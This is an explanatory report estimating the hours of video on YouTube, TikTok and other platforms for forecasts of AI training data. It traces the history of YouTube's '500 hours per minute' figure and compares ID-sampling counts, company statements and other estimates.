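# How Much Online Video Exists for Training AI

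## YouTube's upload rate and the figure of 500 hours per minute

Developers train large AI models on text, images, sound and video, much of it gathered from the public internet. Forecasters who study the pace of AI progress want to know whether and when developers will run short of such data. The question is hard to settle for video because, although people upload enormous amounts of it, no platform publishes the total hours it hosts. Any estimate of the total has to rely on company statements, samples and assumptions.

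These forecasts are usually given in tokens, the units in which a model processes data. For text, a token is roughly three quarters of an English word. Video has no words to count, so forecasters estimate the total seconds of video and multiply by an assumed number of tokens per second. Overestimating the hours of video by a factor of two therefore doubles the token estimate.

Hours of video can measure a platform's stock, which is the total it hosts on a given date, or its upload rate, which is the amount users add per unit of time, usually stated in hours per minute. The stock limits how much a developer could collect today, and the upload rate determines how much will be added by next year. Adding up all past uploads overstates the stock because owners and platforms remove some videos. Forecasters also care mostly about public video, which anyone can find and open, but some uploads are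 private or unlisted.

The best-known figure on the amount of online video is YouTube's upload rate, which is reportedly 500 hours of video every minute. The company did state this figure, but long before most of the sources that cite it were published.

### From 6 hours to 500

YouTube itself began quoting its upload rate in hours of video per minute. In May 2009, *Zoinks! 20 Hours of Video Uploaded Every Minute!*, by a YouTube product manager named Junee, listed rates of 6 hours in mid-2007, then 8, 10 and 13, followed by 15 in January 2009 and 20 at the time of the post. YouTube timed several of its later announcements for the site's birthday in May. The product director Hunter Walk announced 24 hours in a blog post, according to *24 hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute* (2010), a news report of 17 March that year, and YouTube announced 35 hours in November. Google's *Thanks,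 YouTube community, for two BIG gifts on our sixth birthday!* (2011) put the rate above 48 hours on 25 May 2011. YouTube's *Holy Nyans! 60 hours per minute and 4 billion views a day* followed in January 2012, and YouTube (2012) gave 72 hours on 20 May. A year later, YouTube's *Here’s to eight great years* (2013) gave a rate of more than 100 hours.

Cohen (2012), in *YouTube Users Upload 72 Hours of Video Per Minute*, calculated that the upload rate had risen by 1 hour and 10 minutes per month between May 2009 and May 2011, and by three hours per month in early 2012. Over the next twelve months, the rise slowed to an average of about 2.3 hours per month.

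All of these figures came from YouTube. The next official figure, 300 hours per minute, appeared first in the trade press. YouTube's statistics page still gave 100 hours on 2 May 2014. That December, Brouwer's *YouTube Now Sees 300 Hours Of Video Uploaded Every Minute* reported the new rate. The number came from ReelSEO, a video marketing site, and a Google spokesperson had verified it at a partner event in New York. According to Brouwer, YouTube had not updated its statistics page since March 2013, but it soon added the new figure. An archived copy of YouTube's *Statistics* gives 300 hours, and a March 2015 blog post by Digital Stats, *YouTube has more than 1 billion users*, reproduces the same lines.

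It is also the oddest figure in the series, because the rate had grown by half in the year to May 2012 and by 39% in the year to May 2013, then tripled in about eighteen months. Neither YouTube nor Brouwer gave a reason. A surge in uploads or a change in what YouTube counted would explain the jump equally well.

Susan Wojcicki, then YouTube's chief executive, announced the figure of 400 hours per minute on 23 July 2015 at VidCon, an annual online video event. *YouTube Now Gets Over 400 Hours Of Content Uploaded Every Minute* (Brouwer, 2015) covered the speech. In May 2019, Tubefilter's *More Than 500 Hours Of Content Are Now Being Uploaded To YouTube* reported a rate of "more than 500 hours" from recent YouTube press events and noted that the company had not given an upload rate since the 2015 VidCon. Wojcicki herself used the newer figure in a 2019 speech, *Appeal of Conscience Foundation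 Remarks*, and again in *YouTube at 15*, a post of 14 February 2020 for the anniversary of the site's registration.

The last column of the table converts each rate into the hours that a full year at that rate would add.

| Date | Hours per minute | Where the figure came from | Million hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2007 | 6 | YouTube, looking back in 2009 | 3 |
| January 2009 | 15 | YouTube, looking back in May 2009 | 8 |
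| May 2009 | 20 | YouTube | 11 |
| March 2010 | 24 | YouTube | 13 |
| November 2010 | 35 | YouTube | 18 |
| May 2011 | 48 | Google and YouTube | 25 |
| January 2012 | 60 | YouTube | 32 |
| May 2012 | 72 | YouTube | 38 |
| May 2013 | 100 | YouTube | 53 |
| Late 2014 | 300 | Trade press, with Google's confirmation; later YouTube's statistics page | 158 |
| July 2015 | 400 | Chief executive's speech, via trade press | 210 |
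| May 2019 | More than 500 | YouTube press events, via trade press; later YouTube itself | 263 |

The upload rate grew by about 68% a year between mid-2007 and July 2015, then by about 6% a year until May 2019, if the figures of 400 and 500 hours per minute are taken at face value. Both are rounded thresholds ("over", "more than"), so the true pace could have been somewhat different. But even a 2019 rate just short of 600 would mean growth of only 11% a year, so growth had slowed a great deal before the figure stopped changing.

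### A 500 from before 2019

The figure of 500 hours per minute was in print well before YouTube used it. On 13 November 2015 ReelSEO published a forecast, which the video analytics company Tubular Labs (2015) keeps on its website. The writer fitted a trendline to the fourteen figures that had appeared since 2007 and projected 490 hours per minute for that month, more than 600 by May 2016 and perhaps 700 by November 2016, but advised readers to treat these numbers with caution. Tubular Labs lists the headline as "500 Hours of Video Uploaded To YouTube Every Minute [Forecast]", which reads as a statement of fact if "[Forecast]" is dropped.

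By September 2017, an infographic from Filmora, a brand of video-editing software, included the claim that users upload over 500 hours per minute. MarketingProfs summarised the infographic, and Digital Doughnut ran it that month in *Facts and Statistics about YouTube in 2017 you didn't know* (2017). Neither text gives a source. The ReelSEO headline is the most likely origin, but no evidence links them, so the 2017 figure has no known basis. By the time of YouTube's 2019 announcement, the number was true or close to it. The announcement also contradicted the trendline, which had passed 500 in late 2015 and was heading for 700 a year later.

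Second-hand accounts also contain smaller errors, which matter to anyone adding up the series. *5 facts about online video, for YouTube's 10th birthday* (Anderson, Pew Research Center, 2015) still gave 100 hours per minute in February 2015, two months after the trade press had reported 300. In 2019, Tubefilter described the 300 figure as a third-party estimate by Tubular Labs from 2013, which gets the year wrong and leaves out Google's confirmation. ReelSEO's data puts the 15-hour mark in August 2008, while Junee puts it in January 2009. Brouwer misstated 400 hours per minute as 24,000 days' worth of video every minute, when it is 24,000 days' worth every day.

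### How the figure froze

The figure stayed the same after 2019, but sources gave it later dates. An October 2021 copy of YouTube's press page says "500+ hours of content uploaded every minute". Statista's *Hours of video uploaded to YouTube every minute as of February 2022* (2022) gives the date as June 2022 in its text and credits YouTube and Google for the data. Both dates are probably when Statista looked up the figure. Statista also says the rate grew by around 40% between 2014 and 2020, which does not match any of the company's numbers. Growth from 300 to 500 hours is 67%, and growth from 100 to 500 is 400%.

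In February 2024, Epoch AI, a research organisation that publishes AI forecasts, cited YouTube's press page for the same figure of 500 hours per minute. Science World, a school magazine, repeated the figure in September 2025. On 14 August 2026, Sci-Tech Today's *YouTube Creator Statistics By Revenue, Users Earning, Trends and Facts (2026)* reported that users were still uploading more than 500 hours every minute in 2025.

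By then YouTube had dropped the figure from its press page. Copies from January and July 2026 give no rate in hours, only a count of "over 20 million videos uploaded daily". The switch happened some time between Epoch AI's citation in February 2024 and January 2026. The count goes back to a post for the site's twentieth birthday, in which YouTube (2025) reported an average of over 20 million uploads a day and over 20 billion in total, both as of April 2025. RTHK's *YouTube* (2025), a news report by Hong Kong's public broadcaster, carried the daily figure on 24 April.

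YouTube has not explained why it changed the measure, and no newer hourly rate from the company is known. The new figure is also becoming dated, as the July 2026 page repeats the 20 million given in the birthday post fifteen months earlier.

### Testing 500 against 20 million videos a day

At 500 hours per minute, users upload 30,000 hours of video every hour and 720,000 hours every day. That is about 263 million hours a year, or 0.95 trillion seconds, which a forecaster can multiply by tokens per second to estimate the total number of tokens.

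The daily count allows a check. An upload rate is a number of videos times their mean length (total duration divided by the number of videos):

hours per minute = videos per day × mean length in seconds ÷ (3,600 × 1,440)

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours, and the 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. Dividing the 720,000 daily hours among 20 million daily videos gives a mean length of about 130 seconds. If new uploads average about that length, the figure of 500 hours per minute still holds. Each extra second of mean length adds almost four hours per minute to the rate, so a modest error in the length changes the result substantially.

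| Mean length of new uploads | Hours per minute | Million hours per year | Trillion seconds per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 231 | 122 | 0.44 |
| 130 seconds | 502 | 264 | 0.95 |
| 300 seconds | 1,157 | 608 | 2.19 |

The 130-second mean is an estimate that combines the hours uploaded per minute in 2019 with a daily count of uploads from 2025, so it is right only if the hours did not change in between. If the rate had kept growing at its slow pace of 6% a year, it would have reached about 710 hours per minute by April 2025, and the mean upload would then be about 184 seconds long. The company has said nothing that favours either assumption. "More than 500" and "over 20 million" are also both minimums, so dividing one by the other could give a mean that is too high or too low.

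The number of hours uploaded per minute has always depended partly on the average length of videos. The first reason YouTube listed for the growth in 2010 was that it had raised the time limit on users' videos from 10 to 15 minutes, which could increase the hours uploaded even if the number of videos stayed the same. YouTube also cited better phones and a larger file size limit.

Shorts, YouTube's vertical videos of up to three minutes, can by contrast raise the number of uploads much more than the hours uploaded. In an invented example, users upload 3.6 million ordinary videos a day with a mean length of 12 minutes, which comes to 720,000 hours a day, the old rate of 500 hours per minute. Adding 16.4 million Shorts of 30 seconds each raises the daily count more than fivefold, to 20 million, but raises the hours by only 19%, to about 595 per minute. If some creators make Shorts in place of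 longer videos, and ordinary uploads fall by a fifth as a result, the total hours do not rise at all.

Something like this has probably happened, though the real proportions are unknown. Twenty billion uploads over twenty years average 2.7 million a day, so the pace in April 2025 was about seven times the site's lifetime average. Forbes' *YouTube的AI生死局* (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia attributes the growth in the number of videos to AI-generated video and Shorts. The number of videos can grow this way while the hours uploaded rise slowly, stay level or even fall.

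Random samples of YouTube videos can supply a measured mean length, but it may be too high for the formula, which needs the mean length of new uploads. A sample of the whole site includes many videos from before Shorts existed. If Shorts make up a growing share of new uploads, those uploads will be shorter on average than the site's videos as a whole, and multiplying 20 million by the sample mean would overstate the current upload rate.

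### Where 500 is still usable

The figure is good evidence of the upload rate in 2019 and 2020. YouTube's chief executive said at least twice that the rate was "more than" 500 hours per minute, so the figure is a lower bound. It is also the last dated point in the series, which makes it useful for adding up past uploads year by year.

A forecaster who uses 500 hours per minute for 2026 is assuming, usually without noticing, that new uploads average around 130 seconds. A better estimate would start from the 20 million videos uploaded daily, state a range for their mean length and carry the whole range forward, since raising the mean from 60 to 300 seconds multiplies the yearly hours by five. There is no sign that YouTube counted again before repeating the 500-hour figure, so the repetition doesn't show that uploads levelled off after 2019.

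The figure also counts uploads that are later removed. In her 2019 speech, Wojcicki said YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the previous quarter, or about 100,000 a day. That is half of one percent of the 20 million daily uploads in 2025, a small correction even allowing for the gap in years. Owners also delete their own videos. According to MarketingProfs' summary, the Filmora infographic claimed, again without a source, that 32% of videos disappear within 24 hours of upload. If that is anywhere near right, the correction would be large. YouTube also does not say whether its figures include private and unlisted uploads. A steady 500 hours per minute would therefore add at most 263 million hours of public video a year. The true addition would be lower, but the company's statements don't show by how much.

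## Estimating the hours of video on YouTube

One way to estimate the hours of video on YouTube is to add up all the hours users have uploaded since the site opened in 2005. Another is to estimate how many videos the site hosts and multiply by their mean length. For dates between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the two methods give between 2.3 and 3.0 billion hours, though they agree this closely partly because some of the errors cancel out.

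### Adding up past uploads

YouTube's announced upload rates are snapshots, so the estimator has to fill in the months between them. The simplest way is to draw a straight line from each figure to the next. The average rate for the period is then halfway between the two figures, and

hours added = average hours per minute × years × 525,600

because a year has 525,600 minutes. Between May 2013 and late 2014, for example, the rate rose from 100 to 300 hours per minute. An average of 200 over 1.54 years comes to 162 million hours. The table does the same for the whole period, starting from zero in spring 2005 and holding the rate at 500 after May 2019. The top row combines nine shorter steps.

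| Period | Average hours per minute | Years | Million hours added | Running total, billion hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2005 to May 2013 | 28.6 | 8.1 | 122 | 0.12 |
| May 2013 to late 2014 | 200 | 1.54 | 162 | 0.28 |
| Late 2014 to July 2015 | 350 | 0.64 | 118 | 0.40 |
| July 2015 to May 2019 | 450 | 3.79 | 896 | 1.30 |
| May 2019 to end of 2023 | 500 | 4.65 | 1,222 | 2.52 |
| 2024 and 2025 | 500 | 2.00 | 526 | 3.05 |

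The total is about 2.5 billion hours by the end of 2023 and 3.0 billion by the end of 2025. A cruder estimate, which assumes a constant 500 hours of uploads per minute for ten years, gives 2.6 billion.

The early figures hardly affect the total, despite the odd jump from 100 to 300 hours per minute. If the rate had stayed at 100 until just before the new figure came out, the total would fall by only 81 million hours. The assumption about the years after 2019 matters much more. If uploads had kept growing by 6% a year, as they did between 2015 and 2019, the total at the end of 2025 would be 3.4 billion hours instead of 3.0 billion.

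The sum also ignores deletions and may include private and unlisted videos, so it overstates the public stock by an unknown amount.

### Counting videos by guessing their addresses

McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, estimated the number of public videos by random ID sampling, which means guessing video addresses and counting how many exist. Every YouTube address ends in an ID of 11 characters. Each of the first ten can be any of 64 symbols (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, the hyphen and the underscore), and the last can take only 16 values. That makes 64^10 × 16 = 2^64 possible IDs, or about 18.4 quintillion. YouTube picks an unused one at random for each new video, so the share of guesses that succeed is also the share of IDs in use:

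number of videos = 2^64 × (videos found ÷ IDs tested)

Zuckerman (2023), a co-author of the paper, compares the method to dialling random phone numbers in the blog post *How big is YouTube?*. If an area code has 10 million possible numbers and one call in 100 connects, about 100,000 numbers are in use.

YouTube has so few videos relative to possible IDs that testing IDs one at a time would take far too long. The researchers found a shortcut, which Zheng, Keeney and colleagues explain in *TubeStats and TokStats* (2026): YouTube's search engine ignores capitalization, even though video IDs are case-sensitive. One search for an ID that begins with ten letters therefore covers 2^10, or 1,024, IDs. Combining 32 such strings in a single query would cover 32,768, which matches Zuckerman's figure of roughly 32,000 IDs per attempt.

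Even with the shortcut, the search took months on a university computing cluster. It found 10,016 videos, one for every 1.87 billion IDs, according to RedShark News' *YouTube statistics highlight one of the problems with the creator economy*. Dividing 2^64 by 1.87 billion gives about 9.9 billion public videos at the end of 2022. The standard error of the count is about 100 videos, or 1%, so the 95% range for random error is roughly 2% either way.

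A faster method had existed for more than ten years. In *Counting YouTube Videos via Random Prefix Sampling*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2011) found that a search for four characters returned the videos whose IDs began with those characters followed by a hyphen. Each of these five-character prefixes covers a known share of all IDs, so dividing the average number of videos per search by that share gives the total. To check that the searches were complete, they searched for videos that researchers had collected in other ways and whose IDs had their first hyphen in fifth place. The searches missed at most 0.3% of them.

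Zhou and colleagues estimated that YouTube had 502 million videos in May 2011. Adding up the uploads to that date gives 47 million hours, which would make the mean video about five and a half minutes long. That is plausible, since YouTube had only recently raised its limit on video length from 10 to 15 minutes.

Prefix sampling relies on search behaviour that its inventors discovered by accident, so its results might not have been random. McGrady and colleagues compared them with a sample from their own slower method and found the two similar. They have used prefix sampling since, because it produces a new sample in hours. Neither method finds private videos, and prefix sampling also misses unlisted videos because they do not appear in search results.

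Later counts rose quickly. Zuckerman put the total at 13.3 billion videos in December 2023 and estimated that users had posted over 4 billion of them that year. Two months later, McGrady (2024) rounded the total up to 14 billion in *There Are 14 Billion Videos on YouTube*. TechSpot's *YouTube by the numbers* reported the team's figure of 14.8 billion for mid-2024. The newest count, from Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive*, is 19.4 billion as of April 2025.

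Newer samples may be slow to arrive. In July 2026 Zheng and colleagues reported that changes to YouTube's access policies were hindering regular sampling. YouTube has become quicker to slow or block automated queries, which they attribute partly to companies that download videos in bulk to train AI models.

### Why the mean length matters

The videos in the 2022 sample had a mean length of 615 seconds, just over ten minutes, and a median length of 64 seconds. The total length is the mean multiplied by the number of videos, so 14 billion videos come to 2.4 billion hours. Using the median would underestimate the total at 0.25 billion hours, about a tenth as much.

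A summary of the paper on societas.online seems to give the mean video length, 615 seconds, as the median. The median can't be above ten minutes, because the same summary says that 82% of the videos last ten minutes or less.

Long videos account for the gap. According to the same summary, 3.9% of videos last an hour or more. These must make up at least 23% of the hours on the site, or 46% if they average two hours each.

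The mean length is therefore much less certain than the number of videos. In a sample of about 10,000 videos, a single 12-hour recording adds 4.3 seconds to the mean. Ten more, which could easily turn up by chance if such recordings were common enough, would raise the mean and the estimated total by 7%. Assuming a standard deviation of 3,000 seconds, the 95% range for the mean would be about 10% either way, compared with 2% for the number of videos.

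McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman (2025), in *One Platform, Four Languages*, consider the median more useful than the mean because of these very long videos. The median is reasonable for comparing how speakers of different languages use the site, which was their purpose, but it doesn't help estimate total hours. The mean is also falling in their data. In the English sample, it was 635 seconds across all years but 460 seconds for videos uploaded in 2023. Hindi videos, many of them Shorts, averaged 196 seconds overall and 145 seconds in 2023.

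Multiplying a new video count by an old mean length will thus give too many hours. The figure of 2.4 billion hours combines a count from early 2024 with a mean from 2022. For mid-2024, Zuckerman and McGrady use a mean of 558 seconds and about 15 billion videos, which gives 2.3 billion hours, or more than 265,000 years.

### Comparing the two estimates

| Date | Summed uploads, billion hours | Public videos, billions | Mean length, seconds | Count × mean, billion hours |
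|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | 2.3 | 9.9 | 615 | 1.7 |
| Mid-2024 | 2.7 | 14.8 | 558 | 2.3 |
| April 2025 | 2.9 | 19.4 | Unknown | 2.5 to 2.7 |

No mean video length is available for April 2025, so the last row starts from the 2.3 billion hours of mid-2024 and adds the length of 4.6 billion newer videos. The low end assumes that these average 130 seconds, based on uploads of 500 hours per minute and 20 million videos a day. The high end uses 330 seconds, the average for 2023 uploads in the pooled English, Spanish, Hindi and Russian samples.

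The sampled totals are lower than the summed uploads, as expected, because the samples leave out removed and hidden videos. But the gap shrinks from 25% at the end of 2022 to 13% in mid-2024. This could be due to errors in the mean video length or an upload rate that has risen above 500 hours per minute.

The samples can be used to roughly check the rate of 500 hours per minute. If users posted 4 billion videos in 2023, the average video would have to be 237 seconds long to match that rate. At the pooled average of 330 seconds, the rate would be about 700. The four languages may not represent the whole site, and the samples include only videos in which software could identify the language with some confidence. But the count of 4 billion leaves out anything that was removed or made private before the researchers sampled it, so actual uploads were higher. On balance, 500 was probably too low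 for 2023. The summed uploads therefore miss recent growth but include videos that are no longer public, and these errors partly offset each other.

### YouTube's 20 billion and Omdia's 29 billion

YouTube announced "over 20 billion uploaded videos" in April 2025 without saying whether this included private or removed ones. Zuckerman and McGrady repeated their count the next day and got 19.4 billion public videos. They think the total including private and deleted videos was probably well over 20 billion and that YouTube rounded it down to match its twentieth birthday. Their counts imply that the site gained about 15 million public videos a day between mid-2024 and April 2025, which is consistent with 20 million daily uploads if some of those are private or soon disappear.

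The research firm Omdia has published a much higher estimate of 29 billion videos, reported in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026) dates the estimate to 30 December 2025. Omdia also estimated that YouTube holds 280,000 years of content, which is 2.45 billion hours (at 8,766 hours per year), or 305 seconds per video. The total hours are close to the other estimates, but neither of Omdia's numbers is easy to reconcile with the rest of the evidence.

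Users would have had to upload 36 million videos a day for the total to grow from 20 billion to 29 billion in about 250 days. At YouTube's reported pace of 20 million a day, it would have reached only 25 billion.

A garbled line in Advanced Television's report may point to an explanation. The report says that "25 per cent of all 2025 YouTube videos" came in the year's first ten months, which would leave three quarters for November and December. Omdia may have meant that a quarter of all videos on the site date from those ten months. That would be about 7 billion videos, or 24 million a day. Counting back from 29 billion at this rate gives 23 billion in April 2025. That is consistent with YouTube's "over 20 billion", but it is well above the sampled count of 19.4 billion public videos, so Omdia would have to be including non-public videos or overcounting.

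Omdia's estimate of total hours, by contrast, looks too low. It exceeds Zuckerman and McGrady's figure for mid-2024 by only 15,000 years of video, although the number of videos had nearly doubled since then. The 14 billion extra videos would have to average 34 seconds. Omdia says that Shorts make up over 90% of new uploads, which would lower the average. But if those Shorts averaged 30 seconds, the remaining tenth of uploads could average only 70 seconds, which is far too short for ordinary videos.

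Omdia's method might settle the matter, but the full report is available only to subscribers. The public abstract of *YouTube in how big is it and what are people watching* mentions only an "innovative sampling methodology". Until Omdia explains how it reached its figure of 2.45 billion hours, that figure only weakly supports the other estimates.

Eggleston, Handler and Pacheco (2026), in *TUBE-CENSUS*, provide a partial check that starts from channels instead of video IDs. They searched the Internet Archive, which stores dated copies of web pages, and found 106 million YouTube channels captured by the end of 2023. They sampled 34,000 of these channels, making sure to include both rarely and frequently archived ones, and looked up how many videos each had in October 2025. The weighted average was 46.3 videos per channel, which gives a total of 4.39 to 5.34 billion.

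Eggleston and colleagues describe this as 30–36% of YouTube. Those percentages imply a total of about 14.8 billion videos, which is a count from mid-2024, whereas the census videos are from October 2025. If the site kept gaining 15 million public videos a day after April 2025, it had about 22 billion by October, and the share is 20–24%. Because the census leaves out channels that started after 2023 or that the archive never captured, it gives a minimum of about 4.4 billion videos but can't show whether the total is nearer 20 billion or 29 billion.

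### What the videos contain

McGrady and colleagues also watched about a thousand of their random videos and sorted them by content. Video games made up 29% and music 15%, according to IntoTheMinds' *Research reveals YouTube’s most secret stats*. For a sample this size, the figure for games is accurate to about three percentage points. Uploaders' own labels would have been misleading, because they put just under 13% of the full sample in the gaming category (Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*).

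Music is also common in videos about other things. TechSpot reports that 40% of videos had music and no voice-over, a much larger share than were mainly about music. The researchers also looked for still images, and found short clips that were just manipulated photos. Only 38% of videos showed signs of editing, and 14% had a professional set or background.

Most of this material has almost no audience. Zuckerman and McGrady put the median at 41 views and give examples such as classified ads, homework assignments and recordings of condo board meetings. Popular channels add very little to the total hours. Pew Research Center's *Popular YouTube channels produced a vast amount of content* (2019) counted 48,486 hours of video from these channels in the first week of 2019. That is just under 5 hours per minute, or about 1% of the rate YouTube reported that May.

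The hand-sorted sample dates from 2022, when the site had about half as many public videos as in April 2025, so it provides little information about the Shorts and AI-generated clips uploaded since. Its percentages are also shares of videos, not of hours. A three-hour recording of a game counts the same as a ten-second clip, so if game videos are longer than average, they make up more than 29% of the hours.

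## Adding the other video platforms

YouTube's 2.3 to 3.0 billion hours are only part of all online video. One way to estimate the total is to divide that figure by YouTube's share of internet traffic. Another is to estimate the uploads to every other platform and add them. The first method is simple, but Epoch AI has used the same traffic figure to support totals more than ten times apart. The second needs data that are hard to find for most platforms, with TikTok the main exception.

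### Epoch AI's two readings of 7%

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which researchers at Epoch AI updated in June 2024, starts from ten years of YouTube uploads at 500 hours per minute, or 9.5 trillion seconds. To include other platforms, it divides that figure by 0.07, because YouTube had 7% of internet traffic according to the analytics company Similarweb. The paper gives the result in tokens, but it is equal to about 135 trillion seconds of video, or 37.5 billion hours.

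Two months later, in an article on how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI put all the video on the internet at around 10 trillion seconds. It started from the 2.4 billion hours (8.6 trillion seconds) implied by the early 2024 count of YouTube videos. Epoch AI reasoned that the total was "likely not much greater" because YouTube made up 7% of all internet traffic. Its high-end figure was 40 trillion for images and seconds of video combined, less than a third of the June estimate for video alone.

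The June calculation starts from YouTube having only 7% of traffic. If video is spread across sites in the same way as traffic, the other sites together hold 13 times as much as YouTube. The August argument is that 7% is a large share for a single site, so the other sites can add little.

The two caveats would make more sense if they were swapped. In August, Epoch AI noted that traffic and content differ but are "likely well correlated". A close correlation supports the June calculation, which would put the total at about 14 times YouTube's. In June, Villalobos and colleagues conceded that the shares might not match exactly, but found it hard to argue that other platforms had "a larger quantity of varied and useful videos". That supports the August conclusion if they meant all other platforms together. Even if they meant each platform separately, the June total would still require the other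 platforms combined to hold about 13 times as much video as YouTube.

Neither reading is sound, because traffic measures how much video people watch, while the stock is how much video sites host. A video with a million views generates far more traffic than one with ten, but adds no more to the stock if they are the same length. *SILC* (2026), a study of short-video delivery, collected the viewing histories of 100 TikTok users, who saw 332 videos a day on average. A small fraction of the videos received most of the plays. Within a site, a category's share of views can also differ from its share of new videos. *Shorter Is Different* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that gaming made up 27.5% of new videos on the Chinese site Bilibili but only 19.1% of views.

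The 7% is also a share of all traffic, including visits to search engines and shops, which host little video. Dividing by it assumes that those sites hold as much video per visit as YouTube does. The right divisor would be YouTube's share of all hosted video, but calculating that share requires already knowing the total.

Villalobos and colleagues used the same method for text, where it can be checked. If each platform's share of the web's text matched its share of traffic, dividing any platform's text by its traffic share should give the same total for the web. Their four platforms instead gave totals of 140 trillion tokens (Reddit), 580 trillion (Instagram), 1,370 trillion (Twitter) and 3,000 trillion (Facebook). They averaged these and described the estimates as accurate only to an order of magnitude. For video they had only YouTube, so they could not see how much the estimate would vary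 between platforms.

### Counting uploads to TikTok

TikTok reports how many videos it removes for breaking its rules and what share of all uploads they make up. This gives

videos uploaded = videos removed ÷ share removed

TikTok rounds the share to a tenth of a percentage point, so the answer is imprecise. The table's figures for 2025 come from The Himalayan Times. Those for 2026 come from two allAfrica reports titled *Kenya* (2026), one from July for the first quarter and one from November for the second.

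| Quarter | Videos removed, millions | Share of uploads | Implied uploads, billions | Range due to rounding, billions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | 189 | 0.7% | 27.0 | 25.2 to 29.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 184 | 0.5% | 36.8 | 33.5 to 40.9 |
| April to June 2026 | 188.3 | 0.4% | 47.1 | 41.8 to 53.8 |

TikTok's newest report also gives the number of videos published that quarter, "more than 42.2 billion", or 464 million a day, so the division is unnecessary. The division gives a total 12% higher, though TikTok's number is within the rounding range.

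Researchers have also measured TikTok's uploads independently by sampling post IDs. Zheng and colleagues explain that the first half of a TikTok ID records when the user created the post, to the second, so a researcher can choose a time and search only for posts from that moment. Sampling TikTok's IDs can therefore measure the upload rate directly, whereas sampling YouTube's random IDs, which contain no date, first measures the stock of videos.

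Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) used this method to collect more than 99% of the posts from one full hour, and from one minute of every hour in a day. An early version of their paper estimated 117 million posts for that day, 10 April 2024, but the journal version, *Just Another Hour on TikTok* (2026), gives 269 million. The lower number may have covered only posts that were still available. Users created about 12 million posts in the sampled hour, and the researchers could still reach 5 million of them. The same ratio would reduce 269 million to 112 million, close to the early estimate.

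The higher count fits TikTok's own data. The division gives 297 million videos a day for the second quarter of 2025, about 10% more than the sampled day a year earlier. The growth over the next year, 56% or at least 45% allowing for rounding, is harder to explain. The 2026 count may even be too low, because it is unclear whether TikTok's global total includes American uploads. A separate company has provided the US app since January 2026, according to a filing by TikTok in California. *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that this company publishes its own enforcement data.

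Steel and colleagues found that TikTok posts had a mean length of 20.4 to 20.7 seconds. At 20.5 seconds, 269 million posts a day come to about 1,065 hours per minute. That is about twice YouTube's last official rate of 500, and about 1.5 times the roughly 700 that samples suggest for YouTube in 2023. If the mean has not changed, TikTok's 2026 count gives about 1,830 hours per minute, or 960 million hours a year. YouTube's 20 million daily uploads would have to average nearly eight minutes to match that.

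The mean length has to come from uploads, because the videos people watch tend to be longer. The videos in the *SILC* viewing histories had a median length of 23 seconds, and a quarter of them lasted at least a minute, so their mean must be at least 23.5 seconds and is probably much higher.

TikTok's lead depends on counting posts that the public can't see. About 23% of the posts in the sampled hour had been deleted and another 23% were private. TikTok's moderators remove only about 0.4% of uploads, so most of the deletions must have other causes. Only 5 million of the 12 million posts were still reachable, which lowers TikTok's total from 1,065 hours per minute to about 440, less than the estimate for public YouTube videos in 2023.

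The same ratio allows a rough estimate of part of TikTok's stock. Interpolating linearly between the daily counts for April 2024, mid-2025 and mid-2026 gives about 250 billion posts over that period. At 20.5 seconds each, they total 1.4 billion hours, of which about 0.6 billion would still be reachable. Those reachable hours are nearly a quarter of the 2.5 to 2.7 billion public hours estimated for YouTube in April 2025. The TikTok estimate excludes posts from before April 2024 and assumes that the mean length and the share of lost posts have not changed since then.

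### Kuaishou, Bilibili and the missing platforms

Chen and colleagues report upload counts for two Chinese platforms, Bilibili and the short-video app Kuaishou. They collected data on videos uploaded between 29 July and 12 August 2024 and kept those with at least one view in the first week. That left 248.2 million videos on Kuaishou (16.5 million a day) and 4.7 million on Bilibili (0.31 million a day).

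The median video lasted 18 seconds on Kuaishou and 59 seconds on Bilibili, but total hours depend on the mean. Chen and colleagues also report the share of videos in each range of lengths, which sets a minimum for the mean. On Kuaishou, 44.4% lasted up to 15 seconds, 38.6% between 15 seconds and a minute, 14.6% between one and five minutes, and 2.4% over five minutes. Giving every video the shortest length in its range gives a mean of 22 seconds. The same calculation for Bilibili, where 16% of videos ran over five minutes, gives 72 seconds. The true means could be several times higher, because the top range has no upper limit.

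| Platform | Video uploads per day, millions | Mean length, seconds | Hours per minute | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, April 2024 | 269 | 20.5 | 1,065 | Good for the number of posts, but includes photo posts |
| TikTok, April to June 2026 | 464 | 20.5 (from 2024) | 1,830 | Company count reported by the press, with an old mean length |
| Kuaishou, mid-2024 | 16.5 | At least 22 | At least 69 | Large dataset, but only videos with a view |
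| Bilibili, mid-2024 | 0.31 | At least 72 | At least 4 | Near-complete crawl, but only videos with a view |
| Douyin | | | | Number of users only |
| Instagram | | | | Photos and videos counted together |
| Facebook | | | | Posts of all kinds counted together |
| Twitch | | | | |
| Vimeo | | | | |

The empty cells are gaps in the estimate, and the companies may have published figures that would fill some of them.

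Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok run separately by the same parent company, is the largest missing platform with a known number of users. It had more than 700 million in May 2024, according to Social Media Today. But the number of users is a poor guide to uploads. TikTok's roughly one billion users made 269 million posts a day in 2024. Kuaishou had 715 million monthly users in mid-2025, according to *Kuaishou Technology Announces Second Quarter and Interim 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026), but only 16.5 million daily uploads in the 2024 dataset. Applying these two platforms' uploads per user to Douyin gives a range of 16 million to 190 million uploads a day.

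For Instagram, Villalobos and colleagues cite 66,000 posts a minute, a 2022 figure from the software company Domo. They convert this to about 100 million posts a year, but 66,000 a minute is about 95 million a day. The figure mixes photos with videos, so it can't be multiplied by a video length. Their estimate for Facebook, one post per user per month, has the same problem. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) cover rule enforcement, widely viewed content and legal restrictions, not the number of uploads.

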